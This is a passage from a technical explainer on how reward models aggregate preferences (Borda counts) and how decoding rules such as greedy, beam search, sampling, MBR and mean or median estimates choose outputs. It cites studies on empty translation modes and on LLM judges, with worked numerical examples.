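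Reinforcement learning then uses the scores as rewards. The formula allows for noise, but it assumes one set of scores for everyone. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies choices that also depend on something the reward model does not see, such as who is judging. It proves that the fitted scores then rank replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a reply is preferred to the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which candidates earn points for their place on each ballot.

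Their setting assumes unlimited data, with every pair of replies compared equally often. The result then follows in a few steps. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which means that each reply's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

Σ predicted probability that a beats b = Σ actual probability that a beats b

with both sums over all the other replies b. Raising a reply's score raises its predicted wins against every rival, so a reply with more predicted wins has a higher score. Since predicted and actual wins are equal in total, ranking replies by score is the same as ranking them by total wins, which is the Borda ranking.

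The ranking can differ from what most people want. Suppose a model can respond to the undated photograph in three ways. Reply A gives a firm date, reply B gives a date but warns that the print may be a copy, and reply C gives no date. Of the judges, 55% rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
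| A, firm date | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B, date with a warning | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C, no date | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Most people rank A first, so it beats each of the others in a direct comparison, but B has the highest average and so the highest reward. If A's score is set to 0, the fitted scores are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1, reinforcement learning makes B about 200 times as likely as A.

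B wins only because C is among the options. Nobody ranks C first, but everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's average. Without C, the firm date would win by 55% to 45%. Whether a model learns to mention its doubts could therefore depend on which other replies the developers happened to include in the comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda rule. If the 55% who like the firm date pretend to prefer C to B, the averages become 55% for A, 45% for B and 50% for C, so they get their first choice.

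Comparisons also don't measure how much people care. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain 10, mentioning the grants has an average benefit of 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving them out. A reward model trained on numerical ratings with squared error would learn the average benefit and favour mentioning the grants.

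More data would not solve this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The two rankings do agree when the hidden differences amount to similar random noise for every reply. Giving less weight to strong preferences sometimes helps, since a small group with extreme views could otherwise dominate the average.

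They propose that the reward model output a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. Developers can then take a wide distribution as a warning that people disagree or are judging by different standards. They tested this on a public dataset in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels for the two kinds. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary reward model did so for 25% of the prompts.

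The distributions alone did not help. When Siththaranjan and colleagues used the average score, the version that eventually performed best preferred the harmful reply for 32% of the prompts. When they used a very low quantile instead, the score that a reply has only a 1% chance of falling below, the rate dropped to 13%. The version's accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. A reply that is very helpful by one standard and very harmful by another can have a good average score but a bad lowest plausible score.

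## Do language models output their most probable answer?

A language model can assign the highest probability to one answer and still output another, because a decoding procedure turns its probabilities into text one token at a time. "Most probable" can refer to the next token, the whole text, or the answer across all its possible wordings, and these can lead to different answers.

Suppose a model has examined the undated photograph and has only four possible replies. It gives a probability of 0.2 to each of "The print is original", "The photo is original" and "The picture is original", and 0.4 to the single word "Reprint". If every word counts as one token, the most probable first token is "The", at 0.6. The most probable text is "Reprint", at 0.4. The most probable answer is "original", whose three wordings have a total probability of 0.6.

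Someone who wants to identify the print needs the most probable answer, which is the mode of the model's answer distribution. The model doesn't compute that distribution directly, and *CoCoA* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single output isn't enough to determine it.

### What each decoding method selects

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In the example, it starts with "The" and then outputs "original", whichever noun it picks. It finds the most probable answer here only because the three wordings of that answer share a first word. If they began with three different words, greedy decoding would output "Reprint". And if the three texts beginning with "The" gave three different answers, it would output an answer with a probability of 0.2 over one with 0.4.

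Beam search keeps several partial texts. At each step it extends each one by every possible token and keeps the most probable results. With a beam of one, it is greedy decoding. With a beam of two, it keeps both "The" and "Reprint" after the first step, and it returns "Reprint" because no continuation of "The" has a probability above 0.2. A wide enough beam always finds the most probable text.

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the candidate tokens to pieces of a line at which the decoder throws a dart. Greedy decoding skips the throw and takes the longest piece. Truncation removes the tiniest pieces first, and temperature changes the lengths of the pieces. At temperature T, each token's probability p becomes

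p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one favours the likely tokens, and as T approaches 0 sampling turns into greedy decoding.

In the example, lowering the temperature moves the output away from the most probable text. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are squared, so "The" has 0.36 and "Reprint" has 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31%. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead gives 0.04 for each of the three wordings and 0.16 for "Reprint", which rescale to 43% for "original" and 57% for "Reprint". The results differ because token-by-token decoding rescales again after "The", which reverses the reduction that squaring made in the probabilities of the three continuations. Zenn and Geiping (2026) prove in *When are likely answers right?* that no single token temperature reproduces the sharpening of whole texts, unless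 the rescaling factor is the same after every possible beginning.

| Method | Outputs "original" | Outputs "reprint" |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| Beam search, beam of two | 0% | 100% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| Sampling whole texts with squared probabilities | 43% | 57% |
| Most probable of ten sampled texts | 0.6% | 99.4% |

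The method in the last row draws ten texts at temperature 1 and returns the one the model gives the highest probability. That is "Reprint" if it appears at least once among the ten.

### The most probable translation is often empty

For years, translation systems used beam search on the assumption that more probable translations are better. Testing this assumption required finding the most probable translation, which looked impossible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more 20-token sequences than there are atoms in the observable universe.

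*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a slow search method that is guaranteed to find the mode, the model's most probable translation. The search starts from the beam search result and explores other translations branch by branch. Each further token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. The search can therefore abandon a branch as soon as its probability falls below that of the most probable complete translation found so far.

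The experiment used an English–German system and 2,169 sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, the system's most probable translation was empty. The next table shows BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, and how often each method failed to find the most probable text.

| Search method | BLEU | Missed the most probable text | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
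| Beam search, beam of ten | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced usable translations because they usually failed to find the mode. Even a beam of 100 missed it for 54% of sentences. The mode was empty most often for long sentences, and almost always for those above 40 tokens. Three other systems had empty modes for 26% to 48% of sentences, and the largest and most highly tuned of them had the lowest rate.

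Eikema and Aziz examined the rest of the distribution by training systems to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, then drawing 1,000 random translations of each sentence. For sentences held out from the training data, the distinct translations in those draws covered on average only 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair. On separate test texts, they covered 7% to 9% for German and below 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. For many sentences, all 1,000 translations were different.

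In such a flat distribution, the most probable text can be a rare event. Eikema and Aziz found an empty translation among the 1,000 draws for only 3% to 33% of sentences. For those sentences, the draws included about 1.2 empty translations on average. The samples also matched human translations fairly well in length and choice of words, while beam search outputs were usually too short. But a single random sample was a worse translation than the beam search output, sometimes much worse.

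The mode problem also occurs outside translation. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran an exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions from a public collection. The most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of them. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of the model trained further on instructions with full responses, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Some of the non-empty modes were useless too, since LLaMA's often repeated the prompt, and for 46 instructions Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output".

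Most of the instructions for which LLaMA's mode was not empty asked for a fact with one right answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the empty modes mostly occurred on open-ended requests. This pattern would be expected if an empty reply becomes the mode because the remaining probability is split among many good replies.

### How a perfect model can have a bad mode

Yoshida and colleagues argue that a bad mode does not require any mistake by the model. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a share ε of the training examples contain, instead of one of these, one of 10 bad outputs chosen at random. A model that learns this distribution perfectly gives each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10. A good translation is the mode as long as

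(1 − ε)/20 > ε/10

which holds when ε is below 1/3. Such data would have to be terrible before the mode went wrong.

Now suppose the task is to write an abstract for a scientific paper, and a hundred independent choices between two phrasings give 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts. By the same calculation, a good abstract is the most probable output only if ε is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, each bad output is about 10¹⁷ times as probable as any particular good abstract. Sampling from the model will still give a bad output only about once in a trillion times.

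Yoshida and colleagues call the bad outputs low-entropy distractors. Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread, and the bad outputs have low entropy because there are very few ways to write nothing or to copy the input. This explains why the most probable output is empty more often for long inputs. In the translation system Yoshida and colleagues tested, the probability of an empty output fell only moderately as the source sentence grew longer, whereas the number of good translations grows roughly exponentially.

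One example is a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The translation system gives the empty translation a probability of about 1 in 2,700. It gives "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people" about 1 in 15,000, the highest probability of any 12-token translation. The empty translation is therefore over five times as probable as this good one, though sampling from the system would almost never produce it.

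Other kinds of noise affect most samples but not the mode. Suppose each word in all good 100-word stories is misspelled with probability 1/10. A perfect model of these stories produces about ten misspellings per sample, and only about 1 sample in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for this, but that is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The most probable story has no misspellings, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Misspelled stories have most of the total probability, but it is spread over a huge number of texts.

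Real data can contain both kinds of noise. Yoshida's thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), gives the example of predicting the next frame on a television with a bad cable, which adds speckle to every picture and turns one frame in a thousand black. A sampled prediction is speckled, but the most probable prediction is a black screen whenever more than about a thousand pictures are equally likely to come next. Yoshida proposes looking for the most probable frame that isn't black.

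For text, the simplest version of this is to fix the length. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of exactly 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 tokens, and did the same for story endings. The shortest results were often fragments, but nearly all the longer ones were fluent and relevant. Stahlberg and Byrne had obtained similar results on about half of their test set. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU and beam search scored 37.0. Setting only a minimum length did not work, because the search then returned translations only slightly longer than the minimum.

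Exact search with a fixed length took too much computation beyond 12 tokens, and LLaMA's bad modes were not all short. Yoshida and colleagues therefore guided LLaMA's beam search with a classifier that estimated whether a partial reply would turn out well. Human raters preferred the guided reply 55% of the time and the ordinary beam search reply 30.5% of the time, with the rest tied. But the classifier was trained on a reward model's scores, so it may have improved the replies in ways besides avoiding degenerate ones.

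### Bad model, bad rule or bad data?

Stahlberg and Byrne took the high probability of empty translations as evidence that the model did not properly represent what a translation must contain. Eikema and Aziz blamed the decision rule instead, because searching for the mode minimises zero-one loss on whole texts, and nobody judges translations by whether they match the reference exactly. Yoshida and colleagues add contaminated data as a cause that would remain even if the model were perfect.

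The training data certainly contain empty translations. Yoshida's thesis reports that in Europarl, a large collection of parliamentary speeches used to train translation systems, about 0.39% of the German texts, or 1 in 256, are paired with an empty English one. A sentence with more than eight independent choices between two equally good phrasings has more than 256 translations, so each of them is less probable than the empty one.

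If developers deleted the empty examples, a model that still gave the empty text some probability would be wrong about its training data. Yoshida replies that this may be a reasonable generalisation. Europarl also contains translations that stop after a word or two, and a person who had seen those would be unlikely to bet $1,000 to win $1 that a new batch contained no empty ones. But Yoshida partly concedes the point about the model here, since the probability then comes from how the model generalises. The thesis also cites Shi and colleagues, who gave the model a separate stop token for each position in the text and found that beam search then produced far fewer empty outputs.

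In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) tested the effect of contamination directly by replacing some of the translations in the training data with copies of the source sentence. When about 10% of the examples were copies, beam search produced copies about 50% of the time. With the same model, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the sample most similar to the other samples, produced copies less than 10% of the time. They acknowledge that such copies are easy to remove from real data.

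This experiment supports both the contamination and the decision-rule accounts. The data determined which bad text became highly probable, and the decision rule turned a minority of bad examples into half of the output. The decision rule seems more important for the empty translations, because a text with a probability of 1 in 2,700 does almost no harm unless the system searches for the most probable text. Eikema and Aziz go too far in calling the mode essentially arbitrary. If it were, the most probable text of a fixed length should be no better than any other text of that length, but it is usually good.

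Model error matters more for sampling, because small errors in each token's probability add up over a long text. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't show that models are accurate, and note that classifiers can distinguish sampled text from human-written text.

### Greedy decoding and sampling in current models

Current chat systems mostly sample their answers instead of searching for the most probable one. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that default temperatures cluster between 0.6 and 1.0, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer APIs default to 1.0. At a temperature of 0.7, the model in the four-reply example would say "original" 64% of the time and "reprint" 36%. Reinforcement learning often concentrates a model's probabilities, and the sampled answer is then usually also the most probable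 one. When several answers still have substantial probability, the user gets a random draw from the answer distribution.

Greedy decoding does best when the answer is a single token and the model gives it immediately. The most probable token is then also the most probable text and the most probable answer, so greedy decoding minimises zero-one loss. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) argues this for questions about images, where most answers are option letters, numbers, colours, or "yes" or "no". The paper proves that greedy decoding is optimal under a condition on the answer distribution, and in its experiments greedy decoding did better than sampling. Among 177 cases where only greedy decoding was right, the sampling errors included changing 2.6 to 26000.

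When answers are longer, greedy decoding, a random sample and the most probable of several samples can give different results. Vashurin and colleagues found this when they compared the methods on three models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The table shows the accuracy of two of the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require several steps.

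| Model and test | Greedy decoding | Random sample | Most probable sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 7B, multiple choice | 71.3% | 63.9% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 59.0% | 43.0% | 59.7% |
| Falcon 3 7B, mathematics | 77.6% | 31.3% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 54.8% | 23.4% | 26.1% |

On multiple-choice questions, greedy decoding and the most probable sample are almost equally accurate. On mathematics, Falcon's most probable sample is much less accurate than its greedy output, and less accurate even than a random sample. This seems largely due to the same preference for short texts that produced the empty translations. When Vashurin and colleagues adjusted each sample's probability for its length before choosing one, Falcon's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 59.3%.

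How much sampling hurts performance depends on the model and the task. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested Phi-4, a Microsoft model, on converting nested expressions into another form and back. Its accuracy was 35.7% with greedy decoding, 30.7% at a temperature of 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0. Accuracy fell most on the most deeply nested expressions, probably because one bad token can ruin the whole expression. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), by contrast, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash wrote code for three-dimensional objects about equally well at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0. The smaller Flash Lite did best at 0.7. Greedy decoding also made the Flash models reason at much greater length, which raised the cost.

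La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models, including two released in 2026, on 50 questions from each of two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test that the models answered after writing out their reasoning, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. The six lost accuracy because they ran on until they reached the length limit or never gave an answer, not because they chose more wrong options. In three of them, the replies that finished at 1.3 were about as accurate as greedy decoding on the same questions.

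A small calculation shows how this can happen so suddenly. Suppose the right token has a probability of 99%, and 10,000 absurd tokens share the remaining 1% equally. The chance of drawing an absurd token rises from about 0.003% at a temperature of 0.7 to about 20% at 1.3, and few texts stay coherent for long at that rate.

Truncation prevents it by removing improbable tokens before the draw. Top-p sampling, a common version, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. In La Rosa's tests, every truncation method improved the fragile models at a temperature of 1.3, and the best method brought each of them back to within six points of its accuracy at 0.7. For the models that kept their accuracy, no method improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, though the tests had too few questions to rule out gains of up to 9 points. Truncation protects against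 nonsense, but the model can still output either "original" or "reprint", because neither is improbable enough to remove.

Zenn and Geiping asked more generally whether more probable texts are more often correct. They tested eight decoding methods on Qwen and Olmo models of up to 8 billion parameters, using six benchmarks. Across different questions, replies that a model gave a higher probability were usually more likely to be correct, particularly in mathematics. A high probability may partly indicate that the question was easy.

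Among 32 replies to the same question, the relation between a reply's probability and its correctness mostly disappeared. The correlation was negative as often as positive, and its average was above zero on only one benchmark, a set of mathematics problems. It tended to be higher for questions that the model usually got right. Methods that search for more probable whole texts found them, but those texts were not reliably more accurate. Even with the best setting for each method chosen in hindsight, none consistently beat ordinary sampling at a low temperature.

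## Do answers improve when decoding matches the loss?

Answers usually improve on the measure that the decoding targets, but often only slightly unless developers also train the model for that measure. When the plausible answers are far apart, the answer that scores better can be one that lies between them and has no evidence to support it.

### The output that agrees most with the others

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding applies the definition of a Bayes estimate to a model's own outputs ("risk" is another word for expected loss). Let G(h, y) measure how well a candidate output h agrees with a possible answer y. The method looks for

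the h with the largest Σ G(h, y) p(y | x)

If the loss is −G, this is the answer with the smallest expected loss. Nobody can compute the sum over all possible texts, so the usual procedure draws n outputs y₁, …, yₙ at random, compares every pair, and returns the output h with the highest average agreement:

(1/n) Σ G(h, yᵢ)

Ten outputs make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, which is expensive if G is itself a neural network.

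Suppose ten draws from the earlier model with four possible replies contain "Reprint" four times and each of the three wordings of "The print is original" twice. If agreement is the share of words that match, two different wordings of the longer reply score 0.75 against each other and 0 against "Reprint". Each longer reply has an average agreement of (2 + 4 × 0.75)/10 = 0.5, compared with 0.4 for "Reprint", so MBR decoding returns one of the longer replies. If agreement instead requires identical text, MBR decoding returns "Reprint", the most probable text.

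A third choice of G gives 1 if two outputs reach the same final answer, whatever their wording, and 0 otherwise. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) point out in *It's MBR All the Way Down* that MBR decoding with this G is self-consistency, or majority voting, a common way to improve a model's answers to mathematics questions. The model reasons through the question several times, and a program returns the most frequent final answer. This estimates the mode of the answer distribution, which greedy decoding and beam search can both miss.

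Finding the mode by vote can take many samples, especially when the answers are close in probability. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a vote among 11 samples returns "original" about 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 does so about 98% of the time. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a vote among 101 samples returns the more probable answer only about 58% of the time. Even a vote that always found the mode would add no evidence about the print.

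In *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025) weight each sample's vote by exp(R/β), where R is a reward model's score for the sample. As the number of samples grows, the result converges to MBR decoding from the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β, but the model that writes the answers needs no extra training. The weights change the probabilities that the vote estimates, but not the loss.

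### How far the choice of measure matters

Bertsch and colleagues tested several measures of agreement on news summaries. For each article they drew 30 plain samples to represent the distribution and 30 at a lower temperature to serve as candidates. Separate sets make sense because the candidates should be good summaries but needn't be representative. The researchers scored the chosen summaries against human ones using ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which compares meanings with a neural network.

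| Decoding method | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.0 | 88.0 |
| Beam search, beam of five | 43.2 | 87.8 |
| MBR, agreement by ROUGE-1 | 46.9 | 88.4 |
| MBR, agreement by BERTScore | 46.0 | 88.7 |

Each score was highest when decoding used the same measure. But MBR with the mismatched measure still beat greedy decoding on both scores, and on ROUGE-1 it achieved about two-thirds of the gain from the matching measure. Much of the benefit seems to come from choosing a typical output by any reasonable standard. For translation from Romanian, the gain over beam search was small, at 33.6 BLEU compared with 33.2.

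Decoding for a measure also leads to more of the errors that the measure detects poorly. Bertsch and colleagues cite a study of COMET, a neural measure of translation quality that is not very sensitive to names and numbers. MBR decoding with COMET made more errors in both. They cite another study in which people preferred settings other than those with the best automatic score.

### What the convergence guarantee covers

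Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove a limit on how much the method can lose by using samples from a model. Suppose agreement runs from 0 to 1, and let the shortfall be the difference in expected agreement with human answers between the best possible output and the one chosen. With probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ 3√(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d log d) + 2W

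The proof splits the shortfall into two errors. One comes from using n samples and gives the first two terms. The other comes from using the model's distribution instead of the human one. W is the Wasserstein distance between those two distributions, and more samples do not reduce it. For large n, the first term dominates the sampling error, so halving that error takes four times as many samples.

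The guarantee assumes that G is an inner product, meaning that a program can compute G by representing each text as a list of d numbers, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Some versions of BERTScore meet this condition, but COMET does not. The proof also assumes that the best output is among the candidates, which a small sample cannot ensure.

The bound is also very loose at practical sample sizes. With d = 768, a common length for such lists, and n = 100, the second term alone is about 26, although the shortfall can never exceed 1. Even for a perfect model, the bound at 95% confidence stays above 1 until n reaches about 2,900. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the bound to be tight. They also find that with enough samples it is lower than their corresponding bound for the most probable output, and suggest that this may help explain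 why MBR decoding does better in practice. This is weak support, because the method with the lower bound on its error can still have the larger error.

### Numbers written as text

When the answer is a number, a program can read the numbers from the samples and compute their mean for squared loss or their median for absolute loss, without comparing pairs. The result need not be one of the samples.

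Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach for language models in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*. Their example is a product review that reads "This keybord is suitable for fast typers". A model asked for the star rating assigns a probability of 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three and 0.4 to five. Reporting the mode, 5, gives an expected absolute error of 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.8 stars, while reporting the median, 3, gives 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

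The experiments used three sizes of PaLM-2, a Google model, and 1,500 examples from each of two tasks. The first task was to rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, scored by root mean square error. The second was to predict the star rating of Amazon reviews, scored by mean absolute error. Each model generated 16 samples per example. The "matched estimate" in the table is the mean of the samples for similarity and the median for stars.

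| Task and model size | Greedy decoding | Most probable sample | Matched estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, smallest | 1.078 | 1.448 | 1.028 |
| Similarity, medium | 0.685 | 1.019 | 0.649 |
| Similarity, largest | 0.628 | 0.989 | 0.610 |
| Stars, smallest | 0.495 | 0.826 | 0.474 |
| Stars, medium | 0.301 | 0.444 | 0.285 |
| Stars, largest | 0.294 | 0.541 | 0.291 |

The matched estimate has the lowest error in every row, but its advantage over greedy decoding shrinks as the models grow, from 0.050 to 0.018 for similarity and from 0.021 to 0.003 for stars. Lukasik and colleagues note that the larger models' predictions were sometimes less spread out, and when most of the probability is on one number, the choice of estimate hardly matters.

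These results also depend on an adjustment that would change the answer in the keyboard example. Lukasik and colleagues weighted the samples as if the temperature had been 1/4, which means raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling. The three ratings would then have probabilities of about 0.19, 0.19 and 0.61, and the median would be 5, the same as the mode. They explain that the adjustment would be unnecessary if the model's probabilities were accurate. The best-performing estimate was therefore a compromise between the matched estimate and the mode.

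Rare, extreme samples can distort the mean, but they usually affect the median much less. Song and Bahri (2025) warn in *Decoding-based Regression* that a model writing numbers digit by digit has a tiny chance of producing an enormous one. If one of 16 samples gives the photograph's age as 5,000 years instead of 50, the sample mean rises by more than 300 years. Lowering the temperature or removing improbable tokens reduces the risk.

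### Training for the number

The matched estimate is best only under the model's own probabilities, so it can be wrong if they are. Developers can instead train the model so that its mean is accurate. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, doesn't depend on how far a wrong answer is from the right one. If the right score is 1, moving probability from 1 to 2 raises the loss as much as moving the same amount to 5. With unlimited data this would do no harm, because the model would learn the right mean anyway, but with limited data the model may learn better from a loss that penalises 2 less than 5.

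Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), which Lukasik and others introduced in 2025, trains on the squared error of the model's mean:

(Σ k p(k | x) − y)²

where k runs over the possible numbers and y is the correct one. Used alone, this loss has a serious side effect, because it depends on the probabilities only through their mean. A model that gives the photograph a 40% chance of being 10 years old and a 60% chance of being 50 has the same loss as one that is certain it is 34. The training can therefore erase the two modes without any penalty. The version described in *REAL* (2026), which extends the idea to reinforcement learning, adds a cross-entropy term. The true posterior minimises both terms, so the combination protects the modes, at least in principle.

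*RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) compared the main approaches on six text datasets and four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included judging translations and computer code. The paper's own method, also called RELISH, adds a small network that computes one number from the language model's internal activity, without generating text. The table gives averages over all the tests, with the typical error as a percentage of the range of possible values.

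| Method | Correlation with correct values | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Number as written, no training | 0.550 | 25.1% |
| Mean of samples, no training | 0.560 | 25.5% |
| Number as written, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.572 | 18.9% |
| Mean of samples, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.618 | 17.9% |
| RAFT | 0.661 | 15.7% |
| RELISH | 0.729 | 12.6% |

Without training, switching to the mean did not reduce the typical error, even though the mean is meant to minimise squared error. After ordinary fine-tuning, switching helped a little, and training for the numerical loss helped more. RAFT did best with fewer than 256 training examples, and RELISH did better with more than 512. But RELISH outputs a single number, so a user can't tell whether the evidence had one peak or two. Su and Lease mention that RELISH could be changed to output several quantiles.

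Reinforcement learning can also lose the modes. If the reward penalizes each answer separately for its squared error, the expected reward is highest when every answer is the mean. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) proposes a reward that scores several predictions for the same input together, as a distribution.

### Model judges

Developers now often use one language model to score another's replies. The scoring model, or judge, normally outputs one score, which is the mode of its distribution if decoding is greedy, but developers can instead compute the mean from the probabilities of all the scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mode and the mean using four judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to identify which of two replies people preferred,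 with half credit for a tie. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across prompts and test sets.

When the judges scored each reply from 1 to 9 without explaining themselves, GPT-4o's accuracy on the RewardBench test was 84.0% with the mode and 88.0% with the mean. Llama's was 72.2% and 79.3%. Nearly all of the improvement came from breaking ties. With the mode, GPT-4o gave both replies the same score in 17% of cases, and in those cases the better reply had the higher mean 72% of the time. A tie counts as 50%, so breaking ties added 0.17 × 22, or 3.7, of the 4 points gained. For Llama the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. The mean does better here largely because it can show a slight preference that a whole-number score hides. Most of its advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues rounded it to a whole number.

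Asking the judge to reason first often made the scores less accurate, although it usually helps with mathematics. When Wang and colleagues used the mean, judges that scored replies did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. With reasoning, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 79.3% to 72.7% using the mean, but only from 72.2% to 69.6% using the mode. Written reasoning narrows the distribution of scores. For GPT-4o, it cut the standard deviation on the nine-point scale from about 0.8 points to 0.3. Once the judge has written "this reply contains a serious error", its score follows from that sentence, and the probabilities no longer reflect its earlier uncertainty. They describe the score given one line of reasoning, whereas the answer distribution covers every line of reasoning the judge could have written.

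Reasoning still helped small judges that had to name the better of two replies directly, and training can make it useful for scoring too. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) combined written reasoning with RAFT in a model with 7 billion parameters. Averaged over four test sets, the model's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.650, compared with 0.623 for RAFT without reasoning and 0.557 for ordinary training with reasoning. The model had to learn from reasoning in its own style. Training it only on GPT-4's explanations lowered the correlation by 0.094.

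Wang and colleagues also tried a risk-averse mean, which lowers a reply's score according to how far its possible scores fall below their average. In the four comparisons without written reasoning, it was more accurate than the ordinary mean in three, by at most 0.6 percentage points, and slightly less accurate in the fourth.

### When the judge is split

Suppose a judge gives a reply a 50% chance of deserving 1 and a 50% chance of deserving 9, perhaps because it is excellent under one reading of the user's request and useless under another. The mean is 5, which is wrong under either reading. Ranking by the mean also ties this reply with a mediocre one that the judge is certain deserves 5. The risk-averse mean separates them by subtracting √(0.5 × 4²), or about 2.8, from the first reply's score and nothing from the second's.

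The tests of model judges provide little evidence about such cases. A judge split evenly between 1 and 9 has a standard deviation of 4 points, about five times GPT-4o's average standard deviation even when it judges without written reasoning. The mean's good results come mostly from judges choosing between neighbouring scores, and the average of two plausible neighbouring scores is also plausible.

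### Why MBR decoding can choose a compromise

Choosing among actual samples can still give an answer in the gap if there are enough of them. For the photograph, squared loss selects the sample closest to the sample mean, which is about 34 years. Twenty draws from the posterior contain about twelve ages for an original, the lowest typically around 40, so the method reports an unusually low age for an original. A thousand draws usually include at least one age within a year of 34, so the method picks an age in the gap. Taking more samples therefore makes the answer less plausible, even though it brings the expected squared loss closer to its minimum.

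*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) shows that the same thing can happen with text. In its example, a customer's router keeps losing its connection, and the prompt tells a support model to give either repair steps or a draft email requesting a replacement, but not both. Of six candidate replies, two give steps, three are emails, and one mixes the two. Standard MBR decoding chooses the mixture, the only reply that breaks the instruction.

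To see why, suppose two replies of the same kind have an agreement score of 0.6, an email and a set of steps score 0.1, and the mixture scores 0.45 with every other reply. Each reply scores 1 with itself.

| Reply | Average agreement | Average with values below 0.5 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair steps | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Email | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The mixture has the highest average score because it is never very different from any of the emails, although it is less like any one of them than they are like each other. It is the textual counterpart of the mean, and it is the right choice if partial agreement is useful. A reply such as "it is either a reprint from about ten years ago or an original from about fifty" would also score well because it partly matches both groups, and it might be the most useful reply.

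### Choosing within one group

The last column of the table uses the simplest of three remedies that Eikema and colleagues propose. It ignores any agreement below a cut-off, so slight resemblance to the other group doesn't raise a reply's score. The second sorts the outputs into clusters and runs MBR decoding within the largest, which resembles the two-stage decision that led to a report of 50 for the photograph. The third multiplies each agreement by a measure of how similar the two outputs are in kind.

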